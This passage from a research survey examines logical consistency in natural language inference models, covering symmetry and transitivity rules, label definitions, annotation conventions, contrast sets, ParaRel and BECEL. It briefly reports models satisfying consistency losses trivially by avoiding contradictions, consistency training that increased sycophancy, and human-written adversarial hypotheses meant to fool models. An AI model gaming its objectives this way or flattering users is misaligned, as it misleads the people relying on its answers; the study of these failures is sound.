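The model trained with 1% of the labels and the new losses was more consistent on all four measures than the ordinary models trained with every label. Training on labels alone evidently does little to make a model's answers consistent with each other. But the 1% model's accuracy on SNLI was almost ten points lower, so the rules did not replace the labels. With all the labels, the new losses barely changed accuracy.

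### Satisfying the rules by never predicting a contradiction

A model that never predicts a contradiction satisfies the symmetry rule. If it gives contradiction a probability of 0.001 for every pair, its symmetry loss and global violation rate are both zero. The conditional rate does not fully reveal this problem, because the rule's "if" part never holds and the rate becomes zero divided by zero. Training without labels can produce a model that answers "neutral" to every pair, which also satisfies all four transitivity rules.

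The cross-entropy term in the loss penalizes a model that never predicts a contradiction. Each pair labelled as a contradiction adds 6.9 to the loss if the model gives that label a probability of 0.001. Accuracy on labelled pairs also exposes such a model, because SNLI's three labels are about equally common and a model that never predicts one of them can't score much above 67%.

This protection covers only sentences like the labelled ones. A model could label contradictions correctly on SNLI and still avoid predicting them on the captions, which have no gold labels. Li and colleagues' counts suggest that something like this happened. In one run with all the labels, the new losses reduced the number of one-sided contradictions by a factor of 12, from 16,091 to 1,302. The number of pairs with any predicted contradiction fell by a factor of 5, from 26,803 to 5,327, and the conditional rate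 fell by a factor of only 2.5, from 60% to 24%. Much of the improvement in the global rate therefore came from predicting fewer contradictions.

The Berlin rule is an even clearer example. Its global violation rate fell from 1.8% to 0.2%, but its conditional rate fell only from 49.6% to 46.5%. When the rule applied, the trained model broke it nearly as often as before, but the rule applied to only about 400 triples in 100,000, down from 3,600. The conditional rate for entailment chains also barely fell, from 16.0% to 15.1%. Most of the drop in the pooled rate came from the two easier rules, which start with "neutral". A conditional rate is therefore a good guard against avoidance only if researchers report it for each rule, along with the number of cases it is based on.

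Li and colleagues expected more neutral answers because they had paired the captions at random. That may be right, but many of these pairs may count as contradictions by SNLI's standard, since captions of two different photos often can't describe the same picture. Without gold labels for the pairs, we can't tell how many of the lost contradictions were correct.

Later researchers have found the same problem in other tasks. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Learning with Logical Constraints but without Shortcut Satisfaction*, trained a network to recognise handwritten digits but removed the label from every 6. Instead they supplied the rule that if an image looks like a 9 when turned upside down, it is a 6. Existing methods tended to satisfy the rule by never recognising an upside-down 9, so the network did not learn what a 6 looks like. They added adjustable weights that track, for each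 image, whether the rule holds because the "if" part is false or because the "then" part is true. With these weights the network reached 98.8% accuracy, close to the result of training with all the labels. Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, still treat such shortcuts as an open problem, especially when rules provide most of the training signal.

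A model can look consistent in this empty way without any training on rules. Mohammad and Hasan (*Coherence Under Commitment*, 2026) asked small language models whether a set of premises entails a statement, and separately whether it entails the statement's negation. Qwen2.5-3B almost never answered yes to both, but it gave a clear verdict for one side on only 7.4% of the 204 items. TinyLlama-1.1B gave a verdict on 79.4% and violated the rule to some degree on every item. Ranking the models by contradictions alone would put Qwen first. Answering no to both questions is correct when the premises entail neither the statement nor its negation, as in some of these items, so the share of verdicts should be considered alongside accuracy.

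### Later training with logical rules

Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2025), in *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration*, object that losses like Li and colleagues' depend on how one writes a rule. Suppose a model gives "a daffodil is a flower" a probability of 0.9 and "a daffodil is mortal" a probability of 0.3. The product method then gives the rule "if a daffodil is a flower, it is mortal" a loss of 1.10. The logically equivalent rule "if a daffodil is not mortal, it is not a flower" has a loss of 1.95, because the probabilities of its two parts are 0.7 and 0.1.

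Their own method, semantic loss, treats the two facts as independent and takes the negative log of the probability that the rule holds. The rule fails only if the daffodil is a flower and is not mortal, which has probability 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. The rule therefore holds with probability 0.37, and the loss is −log 0.37, or about 0.99, for both wordings.

Calanzone and colleagues used this loss to train Llama-2-7B, a language model from Meta, on simple facts and rules about things such as birds and flowers. They scored it from 0 to 1 on factual accuracy and on several kinds of consistency:

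| Llama-2-7B | Facts | Implication | Negation | Average of six scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| Trained on implication rules | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.66 |
| Trained on implication and negation rules | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.80 |

After training on implication alone, the model was almost always right about the facts, but it gave a statement and its negation the same truth value 99% of the time. Training on both kinds of rule fixed this but somewhat lowered the other two scores. The model trained on both also had a higher average score than Llama-2-70B without this training (0.55), which is ten times its size. In a test on different facts and categories, the same kind of training raised the average from 0.53 to 0.65, but consistency on reversed implications (from "not B" to "not A") fell from 0.84 to 0.59.

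Consistency training can also push a model towards the wrong answer, because it can resolve a conflict between two answers by changing the correct one. In *Position*, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue for training language models on the relations between their answers, but recommend combining this with an ordinary training loss or limiting how far the model can drift from its original behaviour. They also cite an experiment in which consistency training increased sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user.

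*Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) studies judge models, which are language models that decide whether an AI's response breaks a set of rules. A response that breaks one rule breaks the set, so a judge should find a violation of the set exactly when it finds a violation of at least one rule. With 57 rules adapted from OpenAI's guidelines for its models, six judges violated this requirement in 40% to 80% of 500 test conversations. They were usually more lenient when they saw all the rules together.

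Liao and colleagues then trained one judge, Gemma-4-31B, rewarding it when its verdict on the whole set of rules agreed with the original model's separate verdicts on each rule. Inconsistency on new conversations fell from 70.9% to 37.5%. The training changed 36.4% of the verdicts on the whole set but only 3.7% of those on single rules, and the judge still used all three answers ("yes", "no" and "unsure"), so it had not found a trivial solution.

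The result does not show that the new verdicts are more accurate, because errors on individual rules add up. A judge that wrongly reports a violation 2% of the time on each of 57 rules, with independent errors, would report at least one violation in 68% of harmless conversations. Training it to match those separate verdicts would make it more consistent but also more likely to condemn harmless responses.

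## Which logical rules the labels really obey

A broken rule shows that a model made a mistake only if the rule is valid. Blanck and colleagues point out that researchers often take their rules from intuition and leave the three labels undefined. They wrote three possible definitions, worked out which rules follow from each, and compared the results with a trained model's answers.

### Three readings of the labels

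| Reading | a entails b | a contradicts b |
|---|---|---|
| Material conditional | a is false or b is true | a is false or b is false |
| Strict conditional | b is true in every possible situation where a is true | b is false in every possible situation where a is true |
| Strict conditional with a possible premise | The same, and a is possible | The same, and a is possible |

On each reading, a pair is neutral if it is neither an entailment nor a contradiction.

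*What If We Simply Swap the Two Text Fragments?* defines the labels with the material conditional, the "if" of elementary logic, which depends only on what is actually true. Entailment is P → H and contradiction is P → not H, where P is the premise and H is the hypothesis. Blanck and colleagues show that no pair can be neutral under these definitions. Entailment fails only when P is true and H is false, and contradiction fails only when P and H are both true. A neutral pair would need both labels to fail, so H would have to be true and false at once. If P is false, the pair is both an entailment and a contradiction.

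The strict conditional covers all possible situations. "Two dogs are running through a field" is neutral towards "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" because the dogs could be chasing a stick or just running. A contradiction means that no possible situation makes both sentences true. This doesn't depend on the order of the sentences, so contradiction is symmetric.

This second reading gives odd results when the premise is impossible. No situation makes such a premise true, so it both entails and contradicts every sentence. The third reading avoids this by requiring the premise to be possible, so a pair with an impossible premise is neutral by default. This requirement suits SNLI because its premises are captions of real photos.

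Symmetry can fail on the third reading. Bowman and colleagues mention an SNLI pair with the premise "A woman prepares ingredients for a bowl of soup" and the hypothesis "A soup bowl prepares a woman". If the hypothesis is impossible, the premise contradicts it, but swapping the two sentences makes the impossible one the premise, and the pair becomes neutral.

The next table shows when the rules from the two earlier studies hold:

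| Rule | Strict conditional | With a possible premise |
|---|---|---|
| Every sentence entails itself | Always | If the sentence is possible |
| If a contradicts b, then b contradicts a | Always | If b is possible |
| If a entails b, then b does not contradict a | If a is possible | Always |
| If a is neutral towards b, then b does not contradict a | Always | Unless a is impossible and b is possible |
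| The four transitivity rules of Li and colleagues | Always | Always |

All the exceptions involve a sentence that describes something impossible. Without such a sentence, the second and third readings are equivalent.

### Testing the readings on a trained model

Blanck and colleagues had to build mirrored pairs and chains because SNLI has neither. They swapped the sentences in SNLI test pairs and paired up hypotheses that workers had written for the same caption. To make chains, they gave SNLI hypotheses to a 70-billion-parameter version of the language model DeepSeek-R1. For each hypothesis, the model wrote one new caption per label, following instructions similar to those for the SNLI workers. The known labels of two linked pairs then determine the label of a third pair, or at least rule out one label.

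They tested a model based on RoBERTa, which they had trained on a mixture of SNLI and generated pairs. They counted only the cases in which the model had labelled the source pairs correctly. The table shows some of the results, where a dash means that the reading makes no general requirement:

| Known labels | New pair | Entailment | Contradiction | Neutral | Required by the strict conditional | Required with a possible premise |
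|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a contradicts b | b, a | 0.4% | 79.5% | 20.1% | Contradiction | Not entailment |
| a entails b | b, a | 8.4% | 2.4% | 89.1% | – | Not contradiction |
| a is neutral towards b | b, a | 12.8% | 8.7% | 78.5% | Not contradiction | – |
| a entails b, b entails c | a, c | 96.8% | 0.8% | 2.4% | Entailment | Entailment |
| a entails b, b contradicts c | a, c | 0.7% | 98.3% | 1.0% | Contradiction | Contradiction |
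| a entails b, b contradicts c | c, a | 0.1% | 74.3% | 25.5% | Contradiction | Not entailment |

The two readings have different requirements in the first and last rows. In the first row, the model met the strict conditional's requirement in 79.5% of cases and the third reading's in 99.6%. In the last row, it met them in 74.3% and 99.9% of cases. The model scored above 95% on ten of the study's 13 other combinations. Blanck and colleagues conclude that the third reading fits the model better, though they say the evidence does not fully distinguish between the two.

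The gap between 79.5% and 99.6% is weak evidence for the third reading. "Not entailment" allows both contradiction and neutral, so its score adds the 20.1% of neutral answers to the 79.5% of contradictions and cannot be lower than the score for contradiction alone. The third reading also permits a neutral answer after the swap only if the hypothesis is impossible, and few SNLI hypotheses are impossible like the one about the soup bowl. A typical contradiction is "The man is sleeping", which is false of a particular photo but describes something possible. For such sentences both readings require a contradiction in both orders, so most of the 20.1% are violations on either reading.

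The third row gives a cleaner check. On the third reading, a neutral pair can become a contradiction after a swap only if the original premise is impossible. These premises are captions of real photos, so this exception should never apply. The model still predicted a contradiction for 8.7% of the swapped pairs.

The model may also score high on chains because it relies on clues in the hypothesis. Blanck and colleagues noticed that the model tended to repeat a source pair's label when the new pair had the same hypothesis. A model that used only the hypothesis would always do this, and it would never break any of Li and colleagues' four transitivity rules, because the second and third pairs in each rule have the same hypothesis. It could still break the symmetry rule, since swapping the sentences changes the hypothesis. Hypotheses in SNLI reveal a lot about the labels. A version of the model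 given only the hypothesis had an F1 score, a measure similar to accuracy, of about 70%, compared with 90.7% for the full model. These clues may explain some of the difference between 98.3% on the Berlin rule and 79.5% on symmetry.

Even a valid rule can require a label that people reject. Two of the researchers labelled 20 pairs, each made of the first and last sentences of a chain, and for five pairs they agreed on a label that the rules excluded. In one case, the caption describes a man getting his feet wet in front of a wall, and the last sentence is "There's a man outdoors". The rule required entailment, but they chose neutral. This is probably because people accept a hypothesis as "definitely true" when a little doubt remains, and the doubts add up along the chain.

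### "A man" and "the man"

Blanck and colleagues read 50 swapped pairs that the model had wrongly labeled neutral and 50 that it had correctly labeled contradictions. The swap had put expressions such as "a man" and "the man" in an unnatural order in 25 of the wrongly labeled pairs, but in only 8 of the correctly labeled ones.

In one SNLI example, the premise is "A man inspects the uniform of a figure in some East Asian country" and the hypothesis is "The man is sleeping". In this order, "the man" refers to the man inspecting the uniform, who can't be asleep. After the swap, the sleeping man comes first, and "a man" seems to introduce someone else. One man can sleep while another inspects a uniform, so "neutral" is a reasonable answer. This breaks the symmetry rule's assumption that a sentence means the same thing in both positions.

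If these samples are typical, the model labeled about 44% of the pairs neutral when the articles were reversed, but only about 13% of the others. The reversed articles therefore explain part of the 20.1%, but far from all of it. Among the other failures, Blanck and colleagues found seven pairs that one could read as neutral in both orders, three premises with an explicit "not" and one premise phrased as a command. At least 14 of the 50 failures had none of these features.

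The training data also affects the result. Blanck and colleagues trained a second version of the model on sentences generated by Llama 3.3 instead of DeepSeek-R1, and tested both versions on the same 3,237 swapped contradictions. Without the filter for correct source labels, the first version labelled 76.2% of them as contradictions and the second 83.7%, a difference that the wording of the pairs cannot explain.

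Older networks had similar results. *What If We Simply Swap the Two Text Fragments?* reports that six of them correctly labelled between 58.0% and 79.6% of SNLI's swapped contradictions. The best, KIM, used a dictionary of relations such as synonyms and opposites. It did slightly better than the first RoBERTa-based version, although it was less accurate on contradictions in their original order than on entailments.

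One of the six networks was trained with Minervini and Riedel's consistency method. It was 85.4% accurate on entailments in their original order, and it gave 86.0% of them the same label when the two sentences were swapped. Most of those labels on swapped pairs must be wrong, since entailment usually holds in only one direction. The rules allow this error because two sentences with the same meaning entail each other.

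### Whether two sentences describe the same event

The problem with "a man" extends to most captions, which, like the sentences about the sinking boat, contradict each other only if they describe the same event. SNLI's workers could assume that they did. Bowman and colleagues note that a worker given the caption "A dog is lying in the grass" could safely assume that the photo showed only one dog and write a contradiction about that dog.

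Minervini and Riedel's test sets contain an SNLI pair that depends heavily on this assumption. The premise is "A man in a suit walks through a train station", the hypothesis is "Two boys ride skateboard", and the label is contradiction in both orders. Both sentences could be true, since the boys could be skateboarding in another city or in the same station. They contradict each other only if they describe one photo and the caption mentions everything important in it. Blanck and colleagues call this second condition an implicit closed-world assumption.

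The SICK corpus also takes its sentences from captions, but its annotators received no instructions about whether two sentences described the same people or event, and some of the resulting labels conflict. Kalouli, Real and de Paiva (2017), in *Correcting Contradictions*, found that 611 of 9,840 pairs had a contradiction label in only one order. The other order was labelled neutral in 603 pairs and entailment in eight. Each annotator judged a pair in only one order, so these conflicts could arise without any annotator being inconsistent.

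The 611 SICK pairs labelled as contradictions in only one order are 6% of the dataset, but most pairs in the dataset are neutral in both orders. *WordNet for “Easy” Textual Inferences* counts 1,424 pairs labelled as contradictions in both orders, so the 611 pairs are 30% of all pairs with any contradiction label. When a pair is labelled a contradiction in one order, the label for the other order conflicts in 18% of cases, close to the 20.5% for the RoBERTa-based model on SNLI.

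Kalouli and colleagues set aside pairs with grammatical errors, nonsensical sentences or plainly wrong labels. They linked the remaining 520 to the design of the corpus, especially its use of "a" in both sentences. "A fearful little boy is on a climbing wall" and "A fearful little boy is on the ground" contradict each other only if both are about the same boy. Kalouli and colleagues considered treating such sentences as about different people, but that would have made nearly all the pairs neutral, except those in which one sentence is a general denial such as "There is no man chopping a log with an axe". Instead they assumed that both sentences described the same people and event wherever the sentences were simple and similar enough, and they admitted that "similar enough" is hard to define.

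Kalouli, Hu and colleagues (2023) needed further conventions when they later revised the whole corpus in *Curing the SICK and Other NLI Maladies*. They decided that "A woman is walking" contradicts "A man is walking" but is neutral towards "A woman is dancing", because someone can walk while dancing. Both decisions are debatable, but a model could follow either convention in both orders, so uncertainty about the convention doesn't justify changing the answer when the sentences are swapped.

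Swapping two sentences is more likely to change a model's label when it is unclear whether they describe the same photo. After a swap, BERT no longer predicted "contradiction" for 43% of Li and colleagues' random caption pairs that it had given that label, compared with 20.5% for the RoBERTa-based model and 10% to 46% for Minervini and Riedel's three networks on SNLI pairs. Two random captions usually come from different photos, so their label depends on whether one treats them as describing the same photo, and the sentences don't settle that. A model that is undecided between "neutral" and "contradiction" can easily switch when the order changes.

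Doubt about whether two captions describe the same photo cannot be the whole explanation. After the swap, BERT changed 35% of its contradictions to neutral and 8% to entailment. Such doubt might explain the changes to neutral, but not those to entailment, because it gives no reason to think that one caption follows from the other. The RoBERTa-based model switched from contradiction to entailment in only 0.4% of cases. The studies also differ in more than the type of sentence pair. They used different models, and Minervini and Riedel tested theirs on pairs from the training data.

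Models can also carry the assumption of a shared scene into data where it does not apply. Bowman and colleagues trained a network on SNLI and tested it on SICK without further training. It labelled more neutral pairs as contradictions than as neutral, and its overall accuracy was 46.7%. Bowman and colleagues suggest that the annotators' instructions for the two datasets may have differed subtly.

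### Contradictions in mathematics

Mathematical sentences should have these problems less often, since they rarely describe a scene. *Math Natural Language Inference* started from 31 sentences in the abstracts of category theory papers. For each sentence, each of three people wrote one entailed, one neutral and one contradictory sentence. They avoided pronouns without a clear referent and anything that required specialist knowledge. This produced 279 pairs, 93 of them contradictions.

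The researchers then checked whether large language models treated contradiction as symmetric. They report that 49 contradictions were asymmetric out of "495 pairs (5 times 93 contradiction pairs)". The total appears to be a mistake, because 5 times 93 is 465 and the size of the corpus confirms the 93. With 465 pairs, the rate is 10.5% instead of 9.9%. The factor of five presumably stands for the five models the team tested first, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.

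Some of the 49 cases may not show a real effect of the order. A script chose each label by looking for keywords in the first sentence of the model's answer, and the researchers counted answers that fitted none of the labels as neutral, so some labels may be wrong. The researchers also ran each test only once, so some of the differences could be random variation between runs.

The exception in the third reading could also matter in mathematics. One premise in the corpus is "The category of Set-valued presheaves on a small category B is a topos", which is a theorem. The hypothesis is that this fails for some small category. A false mathematical statement is false in every possible situation, so the hypothesis is impossible and the swapped pair is neutral on the third reading. But the writers were supposed to treat mathematical concepts as black boxes. Someone who does not know what a topos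 is can't tell that the hypothesis is impossible, and would expect a contradiction in both orders. The paper does not break down the 49 cases, so it is unclear how many involve impossible statements.

### A transitivity rule that does not hold

The literature includes a rule that if P entails H and P contradicts Z, then H contradicts Z. This rule fails even for ordinary, possible sentences about a single scene, because P may contradict Z on a detail that H leaves out. In the similar Berlin rule, P entails H and H contradicts Z, so P contradicts Z. That rule is valid because P includes all of H's content, so whatever conflicts with H also conflicts with P.

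Three captions from Blanck and colleagues' instructions to the language models give a counterexample:

- P: A brown dog is running across the snowy ground.
- H: A dog is outside.
- Z: A dog is asleep.

P entails H, and P contradicts Z if both are about the same dog. But H does not contradict Z, because a dog can sleep outside. The first two relations imply only that H does not entail Z, since otherwise P would entail Z too.

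The RoBERTa-based model nevertheless labelled H and Z as a contradiction in 82.1% of 2,824 such cases. Some of these answers are right, since "There are animals outdoors" conflicts with "The pets are sitting on a couch" if the couch is indoors. But the model predicted a contradiction about as often, in 84.3% of cases, when P was neutral towards H. It may have been reacting to the wording of Z, since a sentence about sleeping is a common way to contradict a caption. The BECEL benchmark also relies on the variant rule, and a test based on that rule would count the model as consistent in those 82.1% of cases and penalise it for correctly answering "neutral" about the sleeping dog.

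## Test pairs written or checked by people

Jang and colleagues noticed that BECEL's faulty rule failed on some items and paid people to remove them, so the rule does less harm than it otherwise would. In other datasets, people write the test sentences. Some datasets score each answer separately against a gold label, which measures accuracy, while others compare a model's answers on related items with each other.

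### Hard items scored one at a time

Glockner, Shwartz and Goldberg (2018), in *Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences*, took sentences from SNLI's training set and changed one word or short phrase in each. For example, "The man is holding a saxophone" became "The man is holding an electric guitar". A program made the changes using lists of words such as colours, countries and instruments. It used only words that occur in the SNLI training data, so a network could not fail merely because a word was new to it. It also rejected new words that formed combinations with their neighbours that are rare in Wikipedia, such as "Michael Syria" in place of "Michael Jordan".

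Three Mechanical Turk workers then checked each pair. They said whether the two sentences described the same event, whether the second added information, and whether it was ungrammatical. If most of them thought the events were different, the label was contradiction. Otherwise it was neutral if the second sentence added information and entailment if it did not. This produced 8,193 pairs, which people find easier than SNLI: Glockner and colleagues estimate human accuracy at 94.1%, against 87.7% on SNLI. The networks found them much harder:

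| Network | SNLI test set | New test set | Synonyms ("happy", "joyful") | Colours ("red", "blue") | Ordinals ("fifth", "16th") |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAM | 84.7% | 51.9% | 97.5% | 85.0% | 2.1% |
| ESIM | 87.9% | 65.6% | 99.7% | 96.1% | 21.0% |
| KIM | 88.6% | 83.5% | 92.1% | 98.3% | 56.6% |

DAM and ESIM tend to label two nearly identical sentences as an entailment, which is right if the words that differ are synonyms but wrong if they are ordinals. ESIM's accuracy was 98.5% for word pairs that appeared in at least 100 contradictions in its training data, but 40.2% for pairs that appeared in none. The tendency to label similar sentences as an entailment probably also helped DAM pass the consistency test in Minervini and Riedel's study, where it almost always labelled a sentence as entailing itself.

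The score doesn't measure consistency, because each answer is marked separately. It is also easy to inflate. Since 7,164 of the pairs are contradictions, a program that always answered "contradiction" would score 87.4%, more than any network in the study. That program would satisfy the symmetry rule, but it would also label every sentence as contradicting itself. Glockner and colleagues warn about the imbalance and recommend using the set only alongside SNLI's own test data.

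For *Adversarial NLI* (2019), Nie, Williams and colleagues asked people to write hypotheses that a model would misclassify. Each writer saw a short passage and a target label, and tried to write a hypothesis that fit the label but got a different one from the model. After each attempt, the writer saw the model's probabilities and could try again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later rounds. Two other people then checked each hypothesis that the model had misclassified, and a third settled disagreements.

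One passage describes a goose that ran onto a rugby field and ends with the crowd "chanting its name". The hypothesis is "The crowd believed they knew the name of the goose running on the field". The correct label is entailment, but the model predicted "neutral".

Nie and colleagues had people write hypotheses to fool a model in three rounds, first against BERT and then against groups of RoBERTa models that had also trained on the earlier rounds. BERT scored 0% on the first test set because each set contains only confirmed mistakes by the model under attack. Counting only confirmed cases, writers fooled BERT with about 18% of their hypotheses and the later models with 8% to 9%. These rates are a better guide than the 0% score to how often a determined person could find an error.

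The choice of target model also affects comparisons between models. After training on the same data, RoBERTa was more accurate than XLNet, another language model, on SNLI (92.6% against 91.8%). In the third round, where the writers had tried to fool RoBERTa, RoBERTa scored 44.4% and XLNet scored 48.3%.

Accuracy on Adversarial NLI rose slowly as models grew. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) reports that the smaller versions of GPT-3 scored about 33%, no better than chance, and that the largest did only somewhat better in the third round. In *Lost in Inference* (2024), Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues tested six models that had not been trained to follow instructions, including Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters. None exceeded 70% on that round, even with worked examples.

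These scores can't show whether a model contradicts itself either. Many passages have several hypotheses, but the dataset does not record how the hypotheses are related. A model with 70% accuracy could consistently misinterpret certain phrases, or it could give different answers whenever someone rewords them.

### Contrast sets

In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) also had people write test items, but they scored related items together. Researchers who knew a dataset well took items from its test set and made small edits, most of which changed the correct answer. They were not trying to fool a particular model. One original item pairs two photos with the true statement that one shows two chow dogs of similar colour and pose, face to face. Changing "two" to "three", or "chow dogs" to "cats", makes the statement false.

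The original and its edited versions form a contrast set. Besides ordinary accuracy, Gardner and colleagues report "contrast consistency", the share of sets in which a model gets every item right. They covered ten datasets, including these four:

| Task | Edited items per set | Accuracy on original test | Accuracy on edited items | Whole set correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this film review positive? (IMDb) | 1 | 93.8% | 84.2% | 77.8% |
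| Yes/no questions about a passage (BoolQ) | 4.8 | 86.1% | 71.1% | 59.0% |
| Is this statement true of two photos? (NLVR2) | 2.1 | 76.4% | 61.1% | 30.1% |
| Which word does a phrase belong to? (UD English) | 1 | 64.7% | 46.0% | 17.3% |

The edits did not make the film reviews much harder for people. Researchers who had not written the edits scored 94.3% on the original reviews and 93.9% on the edited ones.

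The last row shows what a group score adds. The phrase starting with "with" belongs to "talks" in "They demanded talks with local US commanders", but to "demanded" in "They demanded talks with great urgency". If its results on the two sentences were independent, the program would have got both right in about 30% of pairs (0.647 × 0.460), but it did so in only 17.3%. Gardner and colleagues conclude that it had a fixed preference for one of the two words and almost never changed its answer because of what followed "with". Such a program gets one sentence right and the other wrong, which looks like ordinary mediocre accuracy when the sentences are scored separately.

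Contrast consistency is stricter than logical consistency because it requires every answer to be correct. Take a yes/no question and an edited version that reverses the correct answer. A model that answers "yes" to both contradicts itself. If it gets both wrong, its answers are logically compatible, but the pair still counts as a failure of contrast consistency. A model that gets both right in 60 of 100 pairs, one right in 30 and neither right in 10 has a contrast consistency of 60%, but its answers are logically compatible in 70% of pairs.

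The score also depends on the number of edited items, since a longer set gives a model more chances to fail. It is therefore a poor basis for ranking tasks. A failure is more informative than a perfect score, which would not prove much, as Gardner and colleagues acknowledge, because experts can write only a few of the possible edits.

### ParaRel: one fact in several wordings

In *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) tested whether a model's answer stays the same when a prompt is reworded without changing its meaning. Contrast sets, by comparison, usually test whether the answer changes when the meaning does. The paper's dataset, ParaRel, consists of fill-in prompts such as "Seinfeld originally aired on ___" and "Seinfeld premiered on ___", which suit models like BERT that are trained to predict missing words.

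ParaRel has 328 prompt templates for 38 relations, such as a person's birthplace or a product's maker. Elazar and colleagues started with templates from two earlier collections and removed those that were not correct paraphrases. They added templates based on Wikipedia sentences, wrote others themselves, and had two more experts revise the set. Finally, graduate students judged 156 pairs of templates that were supposed to mean the same thing and 61 that were not. Their judgments matched the intended answer for 95.5% of the first group and 98.3% of the second.

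The model can choose only from a list of possible answers for the relation, so it cannot complete a prompt about a television series with "TV". The consistency score uses only the 31 relations that allow one correct answer, because two prompts about Greece's neighbours, for example, could produce "Albania" and "Bulgaria" without contradiction.

To calculate agreement, one compares the answers for every pair of prompts about the same fact. With n prompts there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs. The larger version of BERT gave these answers to three prompts each:

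| Fact | Answers | Pairs that agree |
|---|---|---|
| Birthplace of Adriaan Pauw | Amsterdam, Madagascar, Luxembourg | 0 of 3 |
| Maker of the Nissan Livina Geniss | Nissan, Renault, Renault | 1 of 3 |
| Maker of Yahoo! Messenger | Microsoft, Microsoft, Microsoft | 3 of 3 |

BERT's first answers, "Amsterdam" and "Nissan", were correct, but its second answers were different. For Yahoo! Messenger, it gave the same wrong answer both times, even though the prompt contains the company's name. It answered "Madagascar" to the prompt "Adriaan Pauw is native to ___", possibly because writers use "native to" more often for plants and animals, and Madagascar is famous for its wildlife.

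When agreement is measured over pairs of answers, a single differing answer lowers the score by more than its share of the answers. If a model gives the same answer to seven of eight prompts, the eighth disagrees with all seven, so agreement falls to 21 of 28 pairs, or 75%. A score of 60% therefore does not mean that 40% of the answers differ from the most common one.

The next table gives the average over the 31 relations. The first row shows the results of a program that gives the most common answer for each relation, whatever the subject.

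| Model | Accuracy on one prompt | Agreement between prompts | Correct on every prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 23.1% | 100.0% | 23.1% |
| BERT-base | 45.8% | 58.5% | 27.0% |
| BERT-large | 48.1% | 61.1% | 29.5% |
| RoBERTa-base | 39.0% | 52.1% | 16.4% |
| RoBERTa-large | 43.2% | 56.3% | 22.5% |
| ALBERT-base | 29.8% | 49.8% | 16.7% |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 41.7% | 52.1% | 23.8% |

Both versions of RoBERTa were less likely than the program that ignores the subject to get a fact right on every prompt. BERT did better than RoBERTa, although RoBERTa had beaten it on many other tasks. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT did better because Wikipedia made up most of its training text but only a small part of RoBERTa's. Results also varied a lot by relation. BERT-large's agreement was 92% for capital cities and 44% for owners of companies and other things.

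Agreement was higher for facts that a model seemed to have learned. For BERT-large, it was 65.2% on facts the model got right on at least one prompt and 48.1% on the rest. But a model can also give matching answers because it has learned very little. A small RoBERTa trained on one million tokens (words or parts of words) was less accurate than a larger one trained on ten million, yet its agreement was higher, at 37.1% against 29.8%. *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?* (2024) did not find this exception in similar models on reasoning tasks, where accuracy and consistency both rose with more training data.

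Elazar and colleagues also trained BERT-base to give similar probabilities to the possible answers on all prompts for a fact. Training on three relations raised agreement on 25 others from 58.2% to 64.0%, and accuracy from 45.6% to 47.4%. They kept the ordinary fill-in training alongside the new objective. Without the fill-in training, agreement reached 80.8% but accuracy fell to 16.9%, below the 24.4% from always giving the most common answer. This result resembles the all-"neutral" answers in Li and colleagues' study.

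Hagström, Saynova and colleagues (2023), in *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency*, found three problems in ParaRel. Some facts have two different answers, such as a games console listed as a product of both Sony and Nintendo. Some answers overlap, so a model that answers "Glasgow" once and "Scotland" the next time counts as inconsistent. Some prompts are awkwardly worded, such as "Anne Redpath died at Edinburgh". The researchers removed the facts with two answers, but kept the other two problems and found that both affected the models' scores. Part of the measured inconsistency therefore comes from the test.

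On the cleaned version, Meta's LLaMA models had an agreement of 67% with 7 billion parameters and 71% with 65 billion. Atlas, a model that looks up Wikipedia passages before answering, reached 74% with only 330 million parameters. Its agreement fell to 60% without the passages, though it had not been trained to work without them. Hagström and colleagues conclude that retrieving passages improves consistency more efficiently than adding parameters. This makes sense for facts, because two wordings that lead to the same passage will often lead to the same answer.

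### How BECEL's 19 tests work

ParaRel tests only rewording. BECEL covers five kinds of consistency on seven datasets, which gives 19 combinations, since not every kind applies to every dataset. Two of the datasets are SNLI and RTE, an older NLI collection with only two labels, "entailment" and "not entailment". The others ask whether:

- the answer to a question about a passage is yes or no (BoolQ)
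- two sentences from the news mean the same (MRPC)
- a word has the same sense in two sentences (WiC)
- a film review is positive or negative (SST-2)
- a news item is about world affairs, sport, business or science and technology (AG-News)

Jang and colleagues made new items from the existing ones and compared a model's answers:

| Kind of consistency | How they made the new item | What they kept | Datasets |
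|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic | Reworded one text with QuillBot, a commercial paraphrasing tool | Pairs that three people rated at least 4 out of 5 for similarity, on average | All seven |
| Negation | Added a word such as "not", or replaced an adjective or adverb with its opposite | Pairs with an average rating of 2 or less that also passed a manual check | BoolQ, MRPC, RTE, SNLI |
| Symmetry | Swapped the two texts | All MRPC and WiC pairs, contradictions in SNLI, "not entailment" in RTE | MRPC, RTE, SNLI, WiC |
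| Transitivity | Combined two pairs that share a sentence | In SNLI, items that at least two of three people accepted; in WiC, all items | SNLI, WiC |
| Additive | Joined two texts with the same label | Texts no longer than three quarters of those in the training data | SST-2, AG-News |

The additive test assumes that two negative reviews are also negative when combined. The negation test uses only items whose original answer is "entailment", "equivalent" or "yes", because negating a sentence doesn't reliably change the other labels. For example, if "There are two boys" is neutral towards "They are brothers", it is also neutral towards "They are not brothers".

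The human ratings are a useful filter, but sentences with an average rating of 4 out of 5 can still differ slightly in meaning. In one SNLI item, QuillBot changed "A boy is pushing a shopping cart" to "A young man is pushing a shopping cart". The premise mentions a boy, so a reader could reasonably accept the first sentence and doubt the second.

### Why the results depend on the task

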